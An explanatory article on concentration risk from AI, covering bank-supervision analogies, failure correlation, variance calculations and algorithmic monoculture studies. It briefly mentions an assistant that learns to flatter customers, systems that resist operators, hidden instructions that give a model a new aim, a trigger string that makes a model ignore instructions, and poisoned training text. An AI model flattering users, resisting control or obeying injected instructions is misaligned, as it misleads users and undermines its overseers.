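# Concentration risk from advanced AI systems that are hard to keep robust, aligned and controllable

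## What concentration risk means when the thing relied on is an AI system

Concentration risk is the risk of a very large loss because many users depend on the same few systems or suppliers. The term comes from bank supervision, where it describes the risk to a bank that has lent too much to one borrower, or to several borrowers who would fail together. Technology writers have since applied it to cloud computing and, more recently, to artificial intelligence, because many companies, public bodies and individuals now rely on a small number of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide variety of tasks).

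The term "concentration risk" comes from lending, where failure means a borrower doesn't repay a loan. It needs some adjusting for AI systems, which can fail in several ways. An AI system can stop working, be tricked, or keep working smoothly towards the wrong goal, and its developers can't yet guarantee against any of these.

### One model, many copies

A developer trains a model once, by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. For the leading models, this takes a great deal of time and money, but copying the result costs almost nothing because the weights are a file. The provider, the organisation that develops the model and offers it to others, therefore loads the same file onto thousands of machines and serves everyone from them. A bank's fraud desk, a pupil doing homework and a company that sells legal software may all be using copies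 of one file.

Copies of an AI model are more likely than human workers to make the same mistake at once, because they all have the same weights. Accountants who went to the same university share some habits, but they tend to make mistakes at different times. If an unusual clause in a contract leads one copy of a model to misread the contract, it will probably mislead the others too, though some may read it correctly because most models' answers vary randomly. When the provider updates the model, every copy it runs can also change overnight.

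Many people rely on an AI model they have never heard of, because other firms use it to make products or further models. A general model used this way is called a base model. A software company may write instructions for a base model, connect it to its customers' files and sell the result under its own brand. Or it may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on the company's own examples. Fine-tuning changes some of the model's behaviour but leaves most of what it learned before in place. In both cases, the result can keep the base model's quirks.

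The product that the customer sees therefore depends on several layers. The application uses a base model, which runs in a cloud (data centres whose owner rents out computing power), and the data centres need specialised chips. A problem in a lower layer can affect those above it, but the layers fail in different ways and at different speeds. If deliveries of new chips ended tomorrow, the installed ones would keep running and the shortage would be felt over months. A cloud outage can stop everything above it within seconds, and everybody notices. A base model can start giving wrong answers without anything stopping. This last kind of failure has no close equivalent in a power cut or a broken cable, and it accounts for much of what is distinctive about concentration risk in AI.

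The layers can hide what engineers call a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. They can also hide a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Suppose a hospital buys its note-taking software, triage software and appointment assistant from three different companies. If all three companies rent the same base model, one flaw in that model can show up in the notes, the triage and the appointments in the same week. A risk manager who only counts suppliers will miss this shared dependence. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes how firms spread their services over several providers, while the separate applications may still run on the same underlying models, cloud infrastructure or technical services.

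### A term from bank supervision

Banks learned about concentration the hard way. Until the United States deregulated interstate banking, the law confined most American banks to a small territory. Banks in Texas and Oklahoma lent heavily to the energy industry, and Texan banks also lent on commercial property, which looks like a second line of business. But the region lived on oil, so demand for offices and shops rose and fell with the energy industry. When energy went into a long slump, the property loans were no refuge. The background note to the BIS's *Workshop 'Concentration Risk in Credit Portfolios'* traces widespread bank failures in Texas, and others in New England, to commercial property lending packed into one area. (The BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, in Basel. It hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for internationally active banks.)

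Supervisors sort such concentrations by what the loans have in common. The Bundesbank (2006), Germany's central bank, distinguished heavy lending to individual borrowers from heavy lending to one industry or region. It also included lending to firms that do business with one another, where one firm's default can cause others to default.

The Central Bank of the UAE's rule *Risk Concentration*, whose wording closely follows the Basel Committee's, defines a risk concentration as "any single exposure or group of similar exposures" that could change a bank's risk profile, or cause losses large enough to threaten its creditworthiness or its ability to maintain its core operations. An exposure is roughly what the bank stands to lose if the other party fails. Supervisors judge "large enough" against the bank's own earnings, capital, assets or overall risk, so the same loan may be a concentration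 for a small bank but not for a large one.

A bank's general capital requirement does not cover concentration risk. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard explains that the basic capital rules assume a bank with "infinitely granular portfolios", as if it had made endlessly many tiny loans and no single one could matter. Real banks have some very large customers, and the BIS's *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018) notes that a bank with a strong capital ratio may still fail when one of them collapses.

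The remedy is to cap a bank's exposure to any one counterparty. If a bank has €10 billion of Tier 1 capital (its own core funds, which absorb losses first), it must report its exposures to a counterparty as a large exposure once they total €1 billion, or 10% of that capital. The total may never exceed €2.5 billion, or 25%. The limit falls to €1.5 billion, or 15%, when the bank and its counterparty are both among the very largest banks, whose failure could destabilise the world's financial system.

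The Committee makes banks treat a group of borrowers as one if its members would very likely fail together, because a bank could otherwise easily get around the cap on single borrowers by lending to several connected firms. Some groups are easy to identify because one firm owns more than half of the voting rights in another. Others are linked economically, such as a landlord and the tenant who pays most of the landlord's rent, or two firms that get most of their funding from the same source and couldn't replace it if it defaulted. A bank need not combine two economically linked firms if it can show its supervisor that a firm would find other partners or other funding "within an appropriate time period".

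The Committee's rule about a shared funder applies to AI almost word for word. With "model provider" substituted for the funding source, it describes two companies that look independent but run on the same model and have no alternative if it fails. The rule's exception also applies, so dependence on a common provider is tolerable when the companies can find another in time.

Lecture slides on *Concentration Risk* from the University of Rome Tor Vergata apply the term to more than loans. They list dependence on specific IT systems among a bank's operational concentrations, alongside dependence on key people. Insurers have started to apply the idea to AI. The Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, warned of "systemic concentration" from reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers, according to Global Reinsurance.

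The analogy has limits. A bank knows exactly how much it has lent, and it can't lose more than that on a plain loan. A company that pays a few hundred euros a month for an AI system that approves its payments can lose far more than the subscription. The viewpoint also differs, because bank supervisors start from one lender and ask what could make it fail, while with AI the bigger worry is often that thousands of institutions depend on the same model. Each institution's dependence can be sensible and too modest to report to its board, so the concentration is visible only to someone who adds them all up.

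### Robustness, alignment and controllability

A lender mostly needs to know whether the borrower will pay, but someone who relies on an AI system depends on at least three separate properties, and each can fail while the other two hold.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or attack. Suppose an accounts office uses a model to read incoming invoices. One supplier redesigns its form and prints the year's total where the month's total used to be, and the model books the wrong figure. The model is still pursuing the intended goal, and the clerk who spots the error can turn it off and type the figures by hand, but it isn't robust to an unfamiliar layout.

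Alignment is how far a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, a shop might set up an assistant to give customers honest advice, but the developer trained it on the ratings customers leave after each chat. Because customers like agreement, the assistant learns to praise whatever they were about to buy. It does this dependably, however busy the shop is or strange the question, and the shop could remove it tomorrow, but it doesn't give the honest advice the shop wanted.

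Controllability is how far people can in practice correct, restrict, stop or replace a system. For example, a haulage company might use a model that plans its lorry routes well. Over three years the human planners leave, and the company comes to base its warehouse slots, drivers' shifts and fuel orders on the model's plan. Then the price goes up, and the company decides to change systems but discovers that this would take half a year. It can still switch the model off, but not without severely disrupting its operations.

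The haulage example is deliberately ordinary because discussions of AI control tend to focus on machines that resist their operators. Such a machine would be both hard to control and misaligned. But "in practice" covers both a system that won't stop and one that its users can't do without, and the second need not be hostile. Poor controllability also does little damage on its own. The haulage company is overpaying, but its lorries still arrive. The harm becomes serious when a robustness or alignment problem appears and the company has to live with it for six months.

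Problems of robustness, alignment and control mix in real incidents. An attacker's hidden instruction may exploit a system's poor robustness to give it a new aim, and the operators may then find they can't interrupt it. Experts on AI safety nonetheless treat these as separate problems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim survey that 75 experts worked on, has separate sections on aligning systems with their developers' intentions, making them robust to failures, and loss of control.

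### A working definition

An AI system carries concentration risk when many people or institutions depend on it or on things made from it, they all depend on the same component, and they can't replace that component or manage without it quickly enough to avoid serious harm.

"Depend" has to mean that users would lose something important if the system failed. The number of users is a poor measure of this. Forty hospitals that use one model to set drug doses depend on it more heavily in this sense than forty million people who use one to choose a film.

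The shared component can be in any layer, from the chips up to the application, so saying that "AI is concentrated" is of little use without specifying the layer and the kind of failure. For example, a power cut at one site might shut down a whole set of systems, even if no single fault could make them all give bad advice.

As for the substitute, the useful word is substitutability: how quickly and cheaply a user can replace one system with another, or do without it. What counts as quick depends on the user. A payment company may have minutes. A tax adviser outside the filing season may have weeks. Call the time that users can tolerate a failure *t*, and the time they need to switch to another system or go back to manual work *s*. If the failure were always obvious, they'd be in trouble whenever *s* was longer than *t*. But somebody has to notice the failure first, which takes a further time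 *d*. So the condition for harm is

*d* + *s* > *t*

A backup system protects against failures that people can see. In an outage, *d* is close to zero, and a firm that has rehearsed the switch will probably be fine. When a model quietly gives wrong answers, *d* may be much larger than everything else. Suppose switching takes two days, users can tolerate 30 days of slightly wrong credit decisions, and nobody notices the pattern for 90 days. The wrong decisions then continue for 92 days, over three times what users can tolerate, and cutting the switching time from two days to one would hardly help.

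Measuring *s* is also complicated because a firm that practises switching on a normal day has the alternative provider's spare capacity more or less to itself. In a real failure, every other customer of the failed system would need that capacity too, and there may not be enough for all of them even if there is enough for any one.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which oversees the financial system as a whole, groups the usual sources of systemic financial risk into liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability and leverage. Common exposures and lack of substitutability are close to the working definition. The ESRB also warns that a small number of AI providers can create single points of failure.

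### Systems that are merely alike

Correlation risk is the risk that systems from different suppliers fail in the same way at the same time because they are alike. For example, two banks might use models from different providers, running on different clouds, and both models might turn down the same creditworthy borrowers because their developers trained them on similar records.

The clearest recent statement of the difference between concentration and correlation is in *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on how losses from AI could spread from one company to many, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. As Cueto (2026) summarises it in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, concentration arises when organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure, so that a single disruption reaches many of them at once.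 Correlation arises when apparently separate systems share data, architecture, decision logic or patterns of behaviour, and so fail alike without a common provider or outage. Correlation is harder to see. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that such links may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, which in the terms used above means a very long *d*.

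An insurer can promise to pay for fires because its customers' houses don't usually burn down on the same day. But if one weakness in AI hits many customers at once, including customers in different trades, the insurer's portfolio is less varied than it looked, as the Texan banks' loans were.

The researchers also sorted AI risks into four zones, by how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. The first zone covers limited losses with plain causes, which are ordinary insurance business. The second covers risks with an identifiable cause that can strike many companies at once, such as a cloud outage. The third covers errors that are hard to explain, which makes it unclear who is liable. The fourth covers systemic risks whose causes and scale are hard to determine in advance. A poorly understood model that is very widely relied on would belong there. Risks can move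 between zones as adoption spreads or controls improve.

The report's evidence is 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists, so it mostly records how one large insurer sees the matter. The researchers didn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, and they didn't assign probabilities to their zones. Their leading example is the 2024 outage in which a faulty update to a security program disabled about 8.5 million devices. That outage had nothing directly to do with AI, and it illustrates only concentration, because a single update from one supplier caused it. The report is good evidence that careful people in the business of pricing risk find the distinction useful, but it isn't evidence of how large either risk is.

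Bankers use "concentration" more broadly. The definition quoted earlier includes groups of similar exposures, so a bank with a hundred unrelated borrowers in the oil trade has a concentration. Treating correlation as a separate risk is useful for AI because the remedies differ. Adding a second supplier helps against concentration but may do nothing about correlation.

Concentration and correlation can be hard to tell apart. For example, two providers may have trained different models on much the same web text, or on the output of a third model. One practical test is what it would take to fix the fault. The problem is concentration if repairing or withdrawing one component would fix every affected system, and correlation if each provider would have to find and fix the fault in its own system.

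Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm or model, as when most large employers in a city screen job applications with one product. Concentration risk is one possible consequence. The effective number of independent systems is how many independent systems would give the same protection as a set of correlated ones. For five models, this number is one if they always make the same mistakes and five if they err independently. Real sets of models fall somewhere in between.

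### Market power and power over people

In everyday speech, "concentration" in AI often means that a few companies dominate the market. Market power, a provider's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers, overlaps with concentration risk because a lack of substitutes contributes to both. People regularly discuss the two together. Bengio's interim survey, for example, put "market concentration risks and single points of failure" under one heading.

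Market power and concentration risk don't always occur together. Half the world's websites may use a free piece of software that volunteers maintain. Its makers have no market power, but a flaw in it would still affect everyone who relies on those sites. The only supplier of AI for reading medieval land registers can charge its twenty customers what it likes, but a failure of its system would disrupt the work of only twenty historians. A competition authority would take an interest in the land-register supplier, even though the free software poses the greater concentration risk.

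Concentration risk also differs from power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control over others. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks described in 86 academic works into 13 categories. One category, "Power", covers the military, economic or political power of those who possess or control AI. Another, "Control", covers AI systems that act against human interests. None of the 13 is devoted to dependence on shared systems. That may be reasonable, because dependence is less a harm in itself than a condition that enlarges other harms. But it means a reader who looks up "concentration" in this literature will usually find work on power concentration.

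Concentration risk comes from dependence, which is distinct from concentration of power. A scrupulously run public utility with no ambition to rule anybody could carry an enormous concentration risk, while a dictator who used a dozen unrelated AI systems could carry very little. Power concentration is a danger in itself, and it matters when comparing a world of few systems with a world of many, but confusing it with dependence makes both harder to analyze.

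*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an essay on the EA Forum, separates the development of leading models, the provision of services based on them, and control over what the systems do. It points out that each can be concentrated while the others are spread out. For example, a few companies might develop all the best models and license them to hundreds of firms, which run them on their own machines for billions of users with their own purposes. The concentration risk from power cuts would then be little, since hundreds of separate hosts won't all lose power together, but the risk from a flaw in the weights would be high, since every host runs a copy of it.

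### Four cases

The working definition should give sensible answers in awkward cases, including the following four, where quick judgements tend to be wrong.

Suppose a customer signs up with five AI providers that have quite different models but all rent their computers from one cloud company. Using all five may well protect the customer against a wrong answer, since different models have a fair chance of disagreeing and so revealing the error. It gives no such protection against an outage of the whole cloud. This is the Basel Committee's case of firms with a common main funder, and bank supervisors would ask whether the five providers could find another source in time. That depends on what fails. A large cloud company runs many data centres, and a fire in one needn't affect the rest, but a failure in something they share, such as the system that checks customers' identities or the one that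 directs traffic, could take them all down. The concentration risk therefore lies in the infrastructure beneath the providers the customer chose between.

In the reverse arrangement, one provider offers many different models. That variety does not protect against events that affect the whole provider, such as bankruptcy, a court order, a break-in at the system that manages customer accounts, or a mistaken policy that management applies to every product. The Basel rules for banks similarly treat companies under common control as one borrower, as a rule, however different their businesses. Variety could give real protection against a technical flaw in one model, provided the models are as different as they seem. They may not be, because models from one company tend to be built by the same people with the same training methods and data, and a wrong idea of what good behaviour looks like could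 find its way into all of them.

A model with a billion users that does only trivial tasks is the easiest case to misjudge. Suppose it suggests captions for holiday photographs. It is plainly a shared component, but if it vanished tonight, people would write their own captions or go without, so it fails the test on both dependence and substitutes. Popularity alone isn't concentration risk. However, this conclusion holds only if the model's access is as trivial as its task. The model may have permission to read every photograph on a billion phones, and perhaps to send messages, and an attacker who took it over could use those permissions. An assessment therefore needs to examine what the system can access, which often goes well beyond what its users think they use it for.

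That leaves the open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Because nobody owns it alone, nobody can raise its price or cut off a customer, and an outage at the developer would not stop copies running elsewhere. Such models appear to reduce market power and power concentration. People often recommend them as a cure for dependence on a few companies, and they do protect against several kinds of failure.

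Copies of an open-weight model share any flaw in its weights. Suppose researchers discover, a year after release, that a certain string of words makes the model ignore its instructions. By then it's running in clinics and factory software, and it has hundreds of fine-tuned descendants, some of which no longer carry its name. A provider that runs its own model could correct every copy in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it has no list of users and can't update their copies itself. Each user can patch, stop or replace their own copy, but nobody can do this for all the copies. Whether this amounts to concentration risk depends on how many users do important work with the model, how many know they're using it, and how soon they'd hear of the flaw.

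## Why a shared fault does more harm than many separate ones

A flaw in one set of weights can affect every copy of the model. If a shared system is as reliable as the separate ones it replaces, the average number of failures stays the same, but they happen together. Whether that is worse depends on how total damage grows with the number of simultaneous failures.

### A hundred institutions

Suppose 100 institutions, such as hospitals, banks or town halls, each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year, and that a failure would be equally bad for each institution.

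If 100 institutions each have their own system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that none fails that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one fails is therefore about 63%. The chance that all of them fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

If all 100 use one system, they all fail together in one year out of 100 and none fails in the other 99. The long-run average is one failure a year in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the danger of sharing a system. Ten years of experience probably won't reveal it either, because the shared system has a 90% chance of having no failures in that time, while the separate systems will have about ten between them.

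The two arrangements differ in their variance, which is the average squared distance between the number of failures in a year and the expected number. The formula is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of institutions, *p* is each system's chance of failing in a given year, and 1 − *p* is its chance of not failing. The correlation between any two systems' failures is *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two systems always fail together. The part before the square brackets is the variance if failures are independent. The brackets account for systems failing together, and they contain *n* − 1 because each system can fail together with that many others.

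With 100 institutions, the variance is 0.99 when *ρ* is 0 and 99 when *ρ* is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two systems, nearly doubles the variance, because each system's failures are correlated with those of 99 others.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

Variance does not affect the average harm if harm is proportional to the number of failures. If each failure costs €1 million, the expected cost is €1 million a year whether or not the institutions share a system.

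A shared system is better than separate ones when harm grows more slowly than the number of failures. Suppose all 100 institutions hold a copy of the same secret, and any failure leaks it. The first leak does all the damage. If each system has an independent 1% chance of failing each year, the secret leaks in 63% of years with separate systems and in 1% with a shared one.

Concentration raises expected harm only when harm grows faster than the number of failures, so that 100 failures at once do more than 100 times the damage of one. If harm equals the square of the number of failures, one failure causes 1 unit of harm, two cause 4, and a hundred cause 10,000. The average number of failures is 1 a year whether systems are separate or shared, but the variance is 0.99 with separate systems and 99 with a shared one. Because the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average,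 expected harm is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 units a year with separate systems and 99 + 1 = 100 with a shared one.

With five independent suppliers, each serving 20 institutions, the expected harm is about 21 units a year. One supplier's failure does 400 units of harm, and the five together average 0.05 failures a year, which gives 20 units. The rest comes from the small chance that two or more suppliers fail in the same year.

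A shared system can still be the better choice if it is reliable enough, and it may well be more reliable than a separate one, since 100 customers can pay for more testing than one. To match the separate systems, it would have to be fifty times as reliable as each of them, failing no more than about once in 5,000 years. To match the five suppliers, it would need to be only about five times as reliable. Nobody can confirm such a low failure rate by watching a system for a few years, so a provider that promised it would have to base its case on the system's design.

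The figure of fifty depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows as the square of the number of failures. If harm grows as the number of failures to the power of 1.5, expected harm is about 1.4 for separate systems and 10 for a shared one, so the shared system needs to be only about seven times as reliable.

### Common causes

Many real arrangements fall between the extremes. A hundred different systems might share a software library, a power supply or a source of training data. Safety engineers deal with this by splitting each component's risk of failure into a part that belongs to the component alone and a part that comes from events that disable all such components together. The common part, as a fraction of the whole, is called the beta factor, and engineers often estimate it with a checklist about design and operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models groups of components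 that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings.

Suppose a tenth of each institution's 1% annual risk comes from one common event. That event happens once in 1,000 years on average, disables all 100 systems and does 10,000 units of harm, so it adds 10 units a year to expected harm. Separate failures add about 1.7. The total, about 11.7, is nearly six times the figure for fully independent systems, although each institution faces the same risk as before.

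| Arrangement | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 100 fail | Expected failures | Expected harm (square of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 63% | practically nil | 1 | 1.99 |
| 100 systems, a tenth of the risk in common | 60% | 0.1% | 1 | 11.7 |
| Five suppliers with 20 institutions each | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 20.8 |
| One shared system | 1% | 1% | 1 | 100 |

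By this measure, the effective number of independent systems has fallen from 100 to about nine. Improving each system on its own hardly helps, because even eliminating every separate failure would cut expected harm only from 11.7 to 10. Halving the common part would cut it to about 7. The common part is also easy to overlook, because in 999 years out of 1,000 the systems behave as if they were independent.

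*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in finance. In its model, a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its losses at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because a bad year for one is usually an ordinary year for the rest. If all 256 share a base model, it falls only to $782. Sharing a model therefore removes much of the benefit of having many agents, though $782 is still only about a third of what a single agent needs. The dollar amounts depend on assumptions about how strongly a shared model correlates the agents' failures, so they illustrate the effect rather than measure it.

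### Which harms grow this way

The argument so far depends on harm growing faster than the number of failures. This can happen in practice, partly because failed institutions may have to queue for repair. Suppose one emergency team can restore one institution a day. A single failed institution waits one day. If 100 fail together, the last waits 100 days, and the waits add up to 5,050 days. The expected total is then about 1.5 days a year with separate systems and 50.5 with a shared one, which is close to the square rule.

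If the provider runs the model itself, though, one correction may fix the fault for every customer, which takes less work than repairing many separate faults. A queue for repairs forms when each customer has its own repair work to do. If a bank's model has assessed borrowers wrongly for three months without anyone noticing, the bank needs people to review the old decisions, and there won't be enough of them if every bank needs them at once.

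Harm can also rise sharply when fallbacks run out. A hospital that loses its triage system can send ambulances to its neighbours. Suppose a region can cope with losing triage systems at ten of its 100 hospitals, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the hospitals use separate systems that fail independently, the chance that more than ten fail in the same year is under one in 100 million. If they all share one system, the chance is 1%, and when it fails no hospital has a working neighbour.

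In a cascade, failures cause further failures. Financial markets are prone to cascades because each trade moves the price that the next trader sees. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines language-model agents in simulated markets and notes that most earlier work on shared algorithms looked at one-off decisions. When similar agents keep trading in a market that their own trades have changed, their errors can compound.

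*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model of such a market by Meng and Chen (2026), who found that systemic risk grows faster than the share of traders who use AI. They checked the prediction against the holdings that large American investors report to the securities regulator. The paper also describes a model by Qiu and Han (2026) in which AI traders encode the state of the market in similar ways. The traders' forecasts can look varied in calm times and still converge under stress. If that is right, correlations measured in calm times will underestimate those under stress.

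Many shared faults do harm only in proportion to the number of firms they affect. If a model fills in tax forms wrongly for 100 firms, and each can correct its own form at its own expense, the total damage is about 100 times that of one bad form. Even then, an insurer that covers all 100 firms may go bankrupt from the combined losses, though no single firm would find its own loss serious.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

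A shared system can also do harm even when it has no fault. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that every firm may rationally choose the algorithm even though the firms would hire better people on average if none of them used it.

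An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, two good and one poor. Recruiters rank the poor candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm never ranks the poor candidate first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. A firm hiring alone should use the algorithm, because its top choice is always good.

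If both firms use it, the firm that hires first gets a good candidate. The other firm takes the second name on the same list, who is good only 45% of the time. Since each firm has an even chance of going first, each gets a good employee 72.5% of the time.

If both firms rely on their own recruiters, the firm that hires first does worse, making a good hire 80% of the time. But the second firm now has its own list, with mistakes independent of the first firm's. It makes a poor hire only if the first firm has taken a good candidate (80%) and its own list ranks the poor candidate first among those left (40%). That happens 32% of the time, so the second firm makes a good hire 68% of the time. The average for the two firms is 74%, which is higher than with the algorithm.

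The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a good candidate under each combination of choices.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 74% | 70% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 89% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 72.5% instead of 74%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

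The harm comes from using the same list twice. A committee that has hired the first candidate on its ranked list and needs one more person could take the second, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under the conditions of the theorem, ranking them afresh is better, because the second choice on the original list is affected by any mistakes made in drawing up that list.

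The theorem depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must be better off when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that all firms will adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off. But if the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from sharing it.

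The measured losses are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm instead of 0.552 without it, on a scale where candidates' values run from 0 to 1. The effect depends on the kind of mistakes that rankings contain. It always occurs under one standard model of ranking and never under another, and in a case with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate one of its own. The result therefore proves that shared algorithms can make decisions worse in normal conditions, but not that they usually do. A loss of a few per cent would be very hard to notice, since no firm sees who would have been hired otherwise.

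### The same people failed every time

Kleinberg and Raghavan study the loss to employers, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study applicants, who may meet the same mistake everywhere they apply. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it as the rate at which people fail everywhere, divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly turn down 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would turn down 0.1% of applicants. If the actual figure is 1%, the measure is 10. If all three use one model that always gives the same answers, the actual figure is 10% and the measure is 100.

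To test whether shared training data raises the measure, they trained groups of small models on German loan records and American census data. In some groups every model learned from the same records, and in others each model learned from different records from the same source. Sharing records generally, but not always, made outcomes more homogeneous. It barely changed the models' error rates, so a check of accuracy would have missed the difference. A check by racial group would also have missed it, because the effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

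The researchers expected systems that shared more of a base model to fail the same people more often, but the results were mixed. When models had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the systems trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people, possibly because they were trained only on this collection and learned its quirks. The base model had learned from a much wider range of images. For both images and text, leaving the base model unchanged and training only a simple final layer led to more shared failures than fine-tuning it.

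These experiments were small by current standards, and the tasks were very different from the decisions that worry people most. Still, they are evidence that systems built on the same base model don't always fail in the same ways.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains part of why shared data is a problem. It examines when one dataset can produce several models that don't all fail the same person. Some errors come from random choices during training, so retraining with new random choices may produce a model that gets the person right. Other errors come from the data, and retraining on the same data won't fix them.

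Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare but well-qualified group, and all lenders train on the same 1,000 records. The records then have a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. If they include nobody, every lender's model may reject the whole group and still be highly accurate overall. To cut the 37% chance to 1%, the lenders would need about 4.6 times as many records.

### The defence of monoculture

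In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the critics have overstated their case. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 result on hiring, so the paper is partly a reassessment by one of the people who started the debate.

They reject the objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the others, because the runner-up at one firm is at the top of the list for the next. The objection works only if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, and then using different algorithms would somehow have to create extra jobs.

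A subtler objection is that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than ninety algorithms are to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can lose out even when the algorithms don't all share a bias. Someone whom all ninety rank second can still end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite. For groups, sharing one algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm puts some group or other at the very bottom, and safer if none does. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find.

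Objections about agency, meaning people's ability to improve their own prospects, don't persuade them either. Sending more applications helps more when firms use different algorithms, but people with money and time can send more. Applicants who want to inflate their scores may be tempted to target a single shared algorithm, but when there are many, an applicant can still pick one firm and learn to score well on its algorithm.

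They take objections about information more seriously. Many independent judgements contain more information than one, so separate algorithms can together pick better candidates than a single algorithm of the same quality. This advantage shrinks as the algorithms' errors become correlated, which is likely when they learn from overlapping data. Researchers have found correlated errors among language models too. Firms also have a reason to look for information their rivals lack, which limits how bad a shared system can get before one of them abandons it.

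The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop exploring. If a shared ranking undervalues an unfamiliar kind of candidate, nobody hires such candidates or finds out that the ranking was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one that has looked better so far. Over a long enough run, separate groups that don't share results with each other are more likely than a single group that shares everything to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. An unlucky start can make one group abandon the better option permanently, but this is less likely to happen to every group. In practice the problem is milder, because large platforms deliberately show some untested options and not everyone follows the recommendations.

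They propose addressing both information problems with an ensemble, which combines the many algorithms into one, for instance by giving each candidate the average of all the scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires, followed closely by firms with separate algorithms. Firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did less well. In simulations of repeated hiring, the ensemble also lost the least value over time, and it revealed about as much about the candidates as the separate algorithms did.

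Building an ensemble may be impractical. Someone would have to collect all the data that the separate firms collect, including personality tests and other extras that each add little. If the separate judgements come from human managers, every manager would have to be asked about every candidate, which removes much of the reason for having an algorithm.

Their reply to the exclusion objection also depends on there being a fixed number of places. A job that one applicant misses goes to another, and roughly the same is true of university places and loans, but not of drug doses. If a shared model recommends the wrong dose for a certain kind of patient, nobody else gets a better dose as a result, and the total harm across 100 hospitals is at least the sum of the harm at each. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

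An ensemble is also a shared system, so we can apply the same calculation to it as to the 100 institutions. Suppose all 100 use one service that takes a majority vote among five AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The vote goes wrong only if at least three fail together, which happens about once in 100,000 years. Expected harm under the square rule is then about 0.1, compared with 1.99 for separate systems. But if a tenth of each system's risk comes from an event that makes all five fail together, the vote goes wrong about once in 1,000 years and expected harm rises to about 10. The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so more than about once in 5,000 years, the institutions would be safer with 100 independent systems.

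## Robustness: faults and attacks that reach every user of a model

The calculations so far used a fixed 1% chance of each system failing in a given year. That is reasonable for accidents, which don't depend much on how popular a system is. But attackers prefer systems with many users, because a single weakness may work against all of those users. Even before a model is released, attackers can corrupt the text it learns from.

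### Ordinary faults

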